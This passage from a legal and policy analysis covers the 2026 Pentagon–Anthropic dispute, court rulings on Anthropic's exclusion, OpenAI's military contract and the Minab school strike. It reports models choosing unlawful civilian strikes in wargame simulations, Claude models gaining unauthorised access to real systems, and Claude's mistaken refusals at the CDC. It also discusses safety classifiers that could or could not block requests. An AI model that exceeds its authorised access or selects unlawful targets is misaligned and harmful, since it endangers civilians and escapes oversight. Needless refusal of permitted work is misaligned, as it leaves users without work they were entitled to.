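| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
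| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The choice of model affected the civilian strikes much more than whether the war was set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East or the South China Sea. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use strike an estimated death toll, based on three similar attacks in the past decade. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

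Even the best of these models chose an unlawful target in one run out of six, which would be an appalling record for a military officer. But the study supports Anthropic's claim only indirectly. All three models are now outdated, and Drinkall did not test Claude. The results for LLaMA and Gemini differed so much that another model might not behave like either. Drinkall used the models as sold to the public and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The setting was also artificial. A menu that offers a strike on a hospital may prompt a model to choose one, and no lawyer or commander could overrule the choice. The models were deciding strategy for a whole country, so the simulation did not measure whether a drone's model could tell a tank from a tractor through smoke.

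Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. They give some reason to doubt that Claude stays within its limits when it acts with little supervision, but they are not evidence about its aim.

The Pentagon hardly contested the point. In his own memorandum, Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", which is a reason to keep any supplier's models away from weapons. The evidence does not establish how often Claude would have attacked the wrong people in February 2026. But whoever wants to use a weapon should have to prove that it is safe enough, and nobody had shown that for Claude. That justifies a temporary restriction, which would need to be justified again for each new generation of models, based on tests that someone other than Anthropic could check.

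### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. Removal was complicated because Claude was part of other companies' software, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after Trump's order. The phase-out period allowed this, but continuing to use Claude seems inconsistent with the finding that it endangered national security systems.

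Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, which it continued to do. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing a parallel case, noted that the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude from its systems. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September.

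The government was less consistent about Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, which is strong at cybersecurity. In April, while Claude was being phased out, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy Mythos, according to press reports cited by Lin. Officials still disagreed in September, when the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

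On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, with the Maven and Palantir work having moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his claim that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he was not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But that official was mainly complaining that the Pentagon's unclassified platform cannot run AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

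The Pentagon missed its original target of the end of August. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). By then Anthropic's two restrictions no longer applied to the work Claude used to do, because the Pentagon had given that work to suppliers that accepted broader terms. Ten days earlier the D.C. Circuit had upheld the designation in the parallel case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, Constantin (2026) reported on 14 October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

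## The court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin set aside one supply chain risk designation, along with most of the government's other penalties. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because Hegseth made the designations under two statutes, which define a supply chain risk differently.

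### Two statutes, two courts

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers military purchasing and addresses the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. A company can challenge a designation under it in an ordinary federal trial court, and Anthropic filed its challenge in Lin's.

The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), is broader. It concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use. As the D.C. Circuit explained, the head of an agency must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though both can come afterwards if an urgent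 national security interest requires immediate action.

Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the 2018 act, and that a supplier has 60 days to request review. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) points out that an appeals court generally cannot hear other federal claims before a trial court has. Anthropic therefore could not take its whole complaint to the D.C. Circuit, and on 9 March it filed both there and in a trial court.

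### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin reviewed three actions: Trump's order to all federal agencies, Hegseth's announcement the same afternoon, and the formal designation of 3 March. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael produced after the first two. By the summer the government had backed away from the memorandum's main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivering it. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the government's reasons, which were the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI.

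That explanation badly damaged the government's case, because the First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for its opinions. In a retaliation case, the company must first show that its protected speech helped motivate the penalty. The government can then try to show that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. Lin held that Anthropic had met its burden and the government had not. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". Their conduct did not suggest that they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael was still negotiating a contract after the designation, and the government was discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's Mythos model.

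Courts sometimes apply a more lenient test, known as *Pickering*, when the government penalises its own employees or contractors for speech, weighing the speaker's interest against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply here and that Anthropic would win even if it did.

Her second ground was due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of a fair procedure. The penalties affected a constitutionally protected liberty interest, and the risk of a mistaken decision was serious. The government had not shown any urgency that would justify acting before it heard from Anthropic.

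Lin's third ground was that the statute, Section 3252, gave Hegseth no power to forbid military contractors all commercial dealings with Anthropic, a ban she called a "secondary boycott". Anthropic, she found, did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors, which Lin found were not harmless. She also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for an agency decision without a reasoned basis.

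Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for the agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling concerned the penalties the government had imposed in addition to making that choice.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during a war. But they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and they agreed to decide the case quickly.

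Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The central question was whether a company can "manipulate" its own product if it acts openly and means no harm. Katsas relied on ordinary definitions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a developer that trains a model to decline a task manipulates the model to deny a function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

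Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", so it could do nothing to a model already on the Pentagon's networks. Katsas thought this missed the point, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training. He wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon would therefore need new versions, and would be exposed to whatever Anthropic had trained into them.

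This describes the Pentagon's dependence fairly, but is a weaker argument that the dependence is dangerous. Testing each new version would give the Pentagon a chance to find new refusals before any operation began. But tests cannot cover every order a commander might give, and a statute about risk doesn't require proof that a failure has happened.

Katsas also wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. The best-documented example is Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin had found no sign that the agency considered them malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. Katsas's other example was the Anthropic executive's question to a contractor, apparently about the Venezuela operation. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, but the majority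 thought it left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

The majority accepted total exclusion as the least intrusive measure reasonably available. Katsas held that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining each contractor's uses of Claude.

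The objection about notice also failed. Hegseth had claimed urgency and designated Anthropic before the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March. Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority held that any earlier error was harmless because Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. It also found no breach of due process. The majority gave too little weight to timing. An official who has already publicly called a company a security threat has a reason to stand by that claim, and contractors may drop the company within days.

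Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

The two courts judged much the same events, and the evidence partly supports each account. The D.C. Circuit majority's account fits the ultimatum of 24 February, when Hegseth made the designation conditional on the contract term. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons the month before. Lin's account better explains the penalties that went beyond the Pentagon's own systems. Anthropic's refusal of the term was a reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but not for a civilian agency to stop, or for an aircraft manufacturer to stop using it for payroll. The D.C. Circuit did not consider those wider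 penalties because it could review only the exclusion under the 2018 act. Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson thought that Anthropic did not meet the 2018 act's definition. (In its summary of the case, the Clearinghouse wrongly reports that she argued it did.) Congress had listed "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as meaning something similar. She also used the act's legislative history to argue that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had not deceived anyone, since it told the Pentagon in advance what it would not permit.

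Henderson also argued that, under what she called the Secretary's "sterilized definition", a contractor that will enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She concluded that the act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

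The text gives the majority some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and a company can extract data without meaning harm. But Henderson has the stronger argument, because the majority's definition has no obvious limit. Software that locks when a licence expires also fails to perform a function because its maker designed it that way, and it would be strange to call every such product a national security risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats.

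According to CCIA, Henderson's dissent dealt only with the statute, so it offers no competing view of the speech or due process claims. If Congress rewrote the definition to require deception, that would resolve Henderson's objection but leave the majority's view of retaliation unchanged.

### What a second developer would risk

Both courts agree that the Pentagon may buy from someone else if another developer has Anthropic's two restrictions in its contract and refuses to remove them. But their rulings would leave that developer in different positions if the government did more than switch suppliers.

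| Government action | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Lawful | Lawful |
| Excluding the model from Pentagon systems and subcontracts under the 2018 act | Not before the court | Lawful on Anthropic's facts |
| Designating the developer under section 3252 | Unlawful on Anthropic's facts | "No quarrel" with Lin |
| Ordering every federal agency to stop using the model | Unlawful retaliation | Not before the court |
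| Forbidding contractors all commercial dealings with the developer | Beyond the statute | Not before the court |

The exclusion is therefore the main danger. If the Pentagon claimed urgency, it could impose the exclusion before hearing from the developer, who could challenge it only in the court that has already ruled for the Pentagon. Good motives would not protect the developer, and neither would a lack of access to the delivered model, since every developer trains its model's next version.

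The exclusion formally covers only work for the agency, but a contractor that uses one model throughout its business may find it simpler to drop that model than to keep it away from military projects. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic products entirely. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

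Lin's ruling offers the second developer less protection than its language suggests. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and hers depended heavily on officials' statements. Trump called Anthropic's staff "leftwing nut jobs", and Michael complained about the press. A more careful Pentagon could cite only the refused contract term, leaving the developer with little evidence of retaliation.

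The developer could try to distinguish its case from Anthropic's. If its restrictions existed only in the contract and its model had never refused a government request, it could argue that it had not manipulated anything. Henderson evidently thought the majority's reasoning would cover contract terms too, but the developer could still make the argument. If it succeeded, developers would have a reason to choose the less effective kind of limit, because training a model to refuse would be riskier for them than a contract term that depends on the customer's honesty.

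The Venezuela episode creates a similar incentive. On a classified network, asking a reseller may be a developer's only way to learn that a customer has broken a restriction. The majority treated one such question as evidence that the supplier was unreliable, so a cautious developer might stop asking, which would make breaches even harder to detect.

The rulings establish that a developer may refuse a contract term, and that it may lose much more than the contract by refusing. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's restrictions were wise, or whether the Pentagon could lawfully have used Claude for what they prohibited, and neither had to consider whether Anthropic could have sued the Pentagon for violating them.

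### The amicus briefs

Fifteen amicus briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Many of the groups that backed Anthropic had reasons to oppose the designation regardless of their views on autonomous weapons.

Former service secretaries and retired senior military officers filed one brief supporting Anthropic. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, filed another with the Institute for Security and Technology, and former national security officials filed a third. Who filed these briefs matters as much as their legal arguments, because the government's case rested on deference to military judgment and these were people who had exercised that judgment. A group of 149 former judges also supported Anthropic.

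In March, the ACLU and CDT asked for permission to argue for immediate relief (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). Other civil liberties groups, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Cato Institute, filed jointly. EFF's *amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026), from the California case, cites precedents that give an idea of the free-speech argument. In *Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court protected government contractors from losing their contracts over their speech. In *Backpage* (2015), an appeals court stopped a sheriff from pressing credit card companies to cut off a website he disliked. Hegseth's attempt to make contractors abandon Anthropic is more like the sheriff's campaign than an ordinary contract cancellation.

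TechNet, CCIA and two other technology groups filed a joint brief as Industry Trade Associations (2026). CCIA later wrote that the D.C. Circuit had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers, and that this created uncertainty for technology firms that want national security work. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation defended Anthropic's First Amendment rights in a brief drafted by the law firm BCLP (2026). Investors, including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, also filed, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. Catholic scholars made a moral argument. Law360 also lists briefs in the California case from a federal employees' union and human rights organisations.

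The only brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who later criticised Lin's ruling. Fifteen briefs opposed the government. The number of briefs on each side is a poor guide to a case's merits, and the government won. But the breadth of the opposition suggests that many suppliers and their investors think the 2018 act, as the majority interprets it, threatens ordinary contract terms.

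### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

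The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases show that the full court is willing to intervene, but not how often it declines. The exclusion remains in force until the full court acts.

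The government appealed Lin's March temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and that appeal was still under way in late April, according to BCLP. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August ruling. In such an appeal, the Ninth Circuit could decide for itself whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech, and a conflict with the D.C. Circuit would make Supreme Court review more likely.

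## OpenAI's agreement and the "any lawful use" contracts

OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it has red lines too, and that existing law and its own technical safeguards will protect them. The company prohibited all military use when Shoker joined in 2021, but dropped that prohibition in 2024.

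### What OpenAI says it secured

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the signing, lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI describes the first two as the same red lines Anthropic had.

OpenAI relies on several safeguards besides the contract. The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI operates its own "safety stack", a set of protections that includes classifiers (programs that check how people use the model). Engineers with security clearance help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", a phrase OpenAI does not explain. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

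OpenAI claimed that this gave it more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, objected that Anthropic's Claude Gov also had written red lines, engineers on site and classifiers that could refuse requests. The court record later supported OpenAI on the classifiers, showing that Claude Gov's monitoring software could not block prompts or report to Anthropic. If OpenAI's filters can block requests and its staff can see the results, OpenAI can detect and stop breaches in a way Anthropic could not. But no clause in the contract language OpenAI published guarantees this control.

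OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule prevents use in fully autonomous weapons because these would need a model on the device itself. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, replies that an AI on a distant server can steer a drone just as a remote human pilot can. The rule excludes weapons that must keep choosing targets after an enemy jams their radio link, but not connected weapons or software that compiles target lists.

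The rule also does not cover models whose weights OpenAI has published. Shoker cited a Bloomberg report from February that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open models. OpenAI said such use would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker pointed out that compliance depends on whether a tool that turns speech into digital commands for a swarm counts as helping to build a weapon. She also expected OpenAI to interpret the word "direct" in a way that allows its models to be part of an autonomous weapon system.

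### The March amendment on surveillance

OpenAI and the Pentagon had negotiated the agreement in a few days, and the public reaction was hostile. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and that a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract and told employees that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By 2 March the two sides had agreed on new language, though according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) they had not yet formally signed it.

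The original clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied even that ban to a list of existing laws. It did not cover information that anyone can buy, such as location and web browsing records from data brokers. Under the new language, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also says it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal data.

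Critics fairly described OpenAI's original clause as merely restating the law, but the amendment goes further. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government may analyse data it has bought from a company largely as it wishes, apart from certain kinds of mobile phone location data. The promise not to track Americans with purchased data therefore rules out something the law allows, and it addresses the practice that worried Amodei most.

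But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to find a foreign agent's contacts in purchased phone records. The search covers a million Americans and returns the names of forty. The Pentagon could say it was tracking the agent and came across the forty incidentally. Tillipman warns that unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

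Tillipman also thinks the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", probably leave the Pentagon to decide what the prohibition covers. That worry is less persuasive for purchased data. Courts generally try to give every sentence of a contract some effect, and the sentence about purchased data would have almost none if it banned only what the law already bans.

OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Naming agencies is simpler than sorting their work by legal authority, because an agency can work under more than one. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, works partly under the law on military operations and partly under the law on covert intelligence (Fortune, 2026). But the affirmation is not in the parts of the contract that OpenAI published, so outsiders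 cannot tell whether it binds the Pentagon.

### What the autonomous weapons clause forbids

OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause. The clause bars the Pentagon from using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

Under current rules, the clause forbids little. Congress has passed no law specifically against autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". If the Pentagon used that directive to approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, the clause would allow an OpenAI model to direct it. The contract is therefore weaker than OpenAI's public red line, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which has no such exception.

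OpenAI says the old standard would still apply if the Pentagon rewrote the directive, for example to let drones defend a base without human judgement, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that American courts would not read the agreement as preserving the law in force when it was signed. A reference to lawful purposes normally means the law at the time the parties carry out the contract. Parties who want to preserve older rules add a "freezing clause", and the published text has none. Howard and Versweyveld cite *Winstar* (1996), in which savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes". By their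 account, the Supreme Court held that this included later statutes.

| Change after signing | If the clause follows current rules | If the clause keeps the rules of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Forbids only what existing rules forbid | The same |
| The Pentagon drops a requirement for human control | No longer forbids the uses which that requirement covered | Still forbids them |
| Congress adds a requirement for human control | Forbids the newly banned uses | Does not forbid them, though the new statute does |

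Howard and Versweyveld have the better reading of the text, but not all their precedents fit. In *Mottley* (1911), a railway had promised a couple free travel for life but could not lawfully keep its promise after Congress banned free passes. A looser directive would allow the Pentagon to remove human control, but it would not prevent the Pentagon from honouring a promise to keep it. OpenAI could have had the limit it describes by leaving out the words about what law and policy require.

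The contract cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence that requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the military deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. OpenAI's best argument is that the date would be pointless unless it identified a particular version. If that is right, the sentence would at most preserve the 2023 testing standard, and the Pentagon could still change the rules on human control. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that it preserves even the testing standard, because they read it as a description of current policy.

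Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee that the published language was "all lawful use" with some "window dressing". That description is too harsh for the surveillance language since the amendment, but it fits the weapons clause well.

### What the contract records show

The classified agreement grew out of an earlier set of contracts. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the potential value of OpenAI's award as just under $2 million, far below that ceiling.

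The contracts were not public until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of documents it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has published them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four contracts contain an "information sharing" provision under which the company and the Pentagon exchange data.

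An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026 covers classified networks and allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. This supports OpenAI's claim that it has staff close to the work, but their job is to help officials use the system, not to inspect how they use it. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that close collaboration of this kind casts doubt on the companies' supposed contractual limits. This collaboration might instead help a developer learn of a breach, if its engineers were free to report one.

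The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which might show whether OpenAI can monitor or block military requests, but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts, which might include one.

The records help answer a question Tillipman raised in March, when OpenAI had not said what type of contract it had signed. The February document amends the 2025 award, which HigherGov lists as an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form outside the main federal purchasing rules. Poulson, who reported on a separate OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, explains that the government's public spending website does not have to list such agreements. Tillipman says they also have no standard dispute procedure, so a developer has only the remedies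 it negotiated. Even under an ordinary contract, a developer would usually have to keep supplying the product and seek money later.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a disputed version of the contract, in which OpenAI would refine "Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI says the disputed version was an early Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was the signed contract, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The Pentagon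 says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. Both facts count against OpenAI's account. On the other hand, OpenAI and the Pentagon have both issued flat denials, which the release of the final text could disprove. The 27 February amendment has a section on Mission Models under the same heading, but the government blacked out its contents.

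Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguarding. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals, like those Claude gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with separate filters still blocking forbidden uses. Either way, if the model rarely refuses, blocking those uses would depend mostly on the filters.

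### Who else accepted the clause

xAI agreed to classified use of Grok in February, before OpenAI signed. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* cites reports that it accepted no restrictions. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, gave a different account. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Lewin as writing that the Pentagon's contracts refer to existing legal authorities and include agreed safety mechanisms, that xAI and OpenAI both accepted these terms, and that Anthropic had rejected the same "compromise". Even if Lewin is right, the compromise did not yet include the wording on purchased data, which OpenAI obtained several days after Amodei's refusal.

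Google signed in April. On 1 May, the War Department announced a list of eight suppliers for "lawful operational use": Google, xAI (under the name of its new parent, SpaceX), OpenAI, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, and a start-up called Reflection. Oracle (2026) used nearly the same words, "for lawful use", in its own announcement. A model developer that accepts this clause gives up limits on what its model will do, but a cloud company may be hosting a model that somebody else trained and can do little about that model's refusals.

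The eight contracts may also differ. SecurityWeek reports that one of the companies said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms. She asked whether they were identical, whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, and whether any company had received narrower language that the Pentagon never offered Anthropic. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. It is a bad sign for democratic oversight that a senator had to ask such basic questions two months after the announcement.

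### Competition and the case for staying in

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon, but other suppliers' models had replaced Claude by October. A developer that expects to be replaced has a reason to sign, since refusing would lose it the contract without preventing the use it objects to. If every developer reasons this way, they will all accept the "any lawful use" clause, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

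In February, before Anthropic's deadline, Just Security proposed that AI companies reject the Pentagon's demand together, since only a few make the most capable models. It warned that if the others instead took advantage of Anthropic's restraint, every powerful customer would learn that pressure works. But xAI had already signed, and Altman told employees that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want". A joint refusal by the others could have worked only while xAI's model, Grok, was clearly inferior. It would also have strengthened the Pentagon's democratic objection, and a formal pact among rivals might have raised antitrust problems.

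OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its own terms to every AI developer. A shared minimum could have stopped companies from dropping safeguards to win contracts, while still giving the military access to AI. But within two months, Google had reportedly accepted weaker terms on its safety settings.

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that only a developer that stays can build safeguards into the system. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control over deployment may constrain the Pentagon more than the express restrictions Anthropic wanted. This is plausible because a filter can stop a request immediately, while a contract dispute may take years.

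OpenAI's position is uncertain when its filters block something lawful, which is when they matter most. Its contract permits all lawful purposes, and Hegseth's January memorandum rejects suppliers' limits on lawful use. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them", but that leverage lasts only while rivals' models are worse.

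The D.C. Circuit's September ruling adds a legal risk. The majority reasoned that a developer manipulates its product when it trains a model to decline a task, and a filter that blocks a lawful request has the same effect. The Pentagon's agreement to OpenAI's filters might not protect OpenAI, because Anthropic was not protected by the contract the Pentagon awarded it while both of Anthropic's restrictions were in force.

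If OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful request and the Pentagon then went without what it had asked for, that would be good evidence for staying in the agreement. The people most likely to know of such a case work on classified networks and probably could not talk about it.

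## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. That morning a missile destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Claude, to help choose targets across the country. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or Claude contributed to the attack on the school. The strike still raises a serious question about whether developers' restrictions cover enough, because no developer's known restrictions forbade using AI to prepare a target that an officer then approved.

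### The attack and the death toll

Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* reconstructs the attack from more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs. The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By October 2016 new walls separated it from the compound, and it had three gates of its own. Later images show painted playground markings and, on school days, people outside the entrances.

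American and Israeli air strikes began at about 9.45 local time. School staff started calling parents at around 10, but many pupils came from villages and were still waiting when the missile hit. Iranian officials put the time of the hit at 10.45. The attack also damaged or destroyed at least 12 structures in the compound, the nearest 74 metres from the school. Amnesty concluded that a guided weapon had struck the school directly, probably a Tomahawk, which only American forces use in this war. It could not confirm the type because the missile in the video it verified landed on the compound rather than the school.

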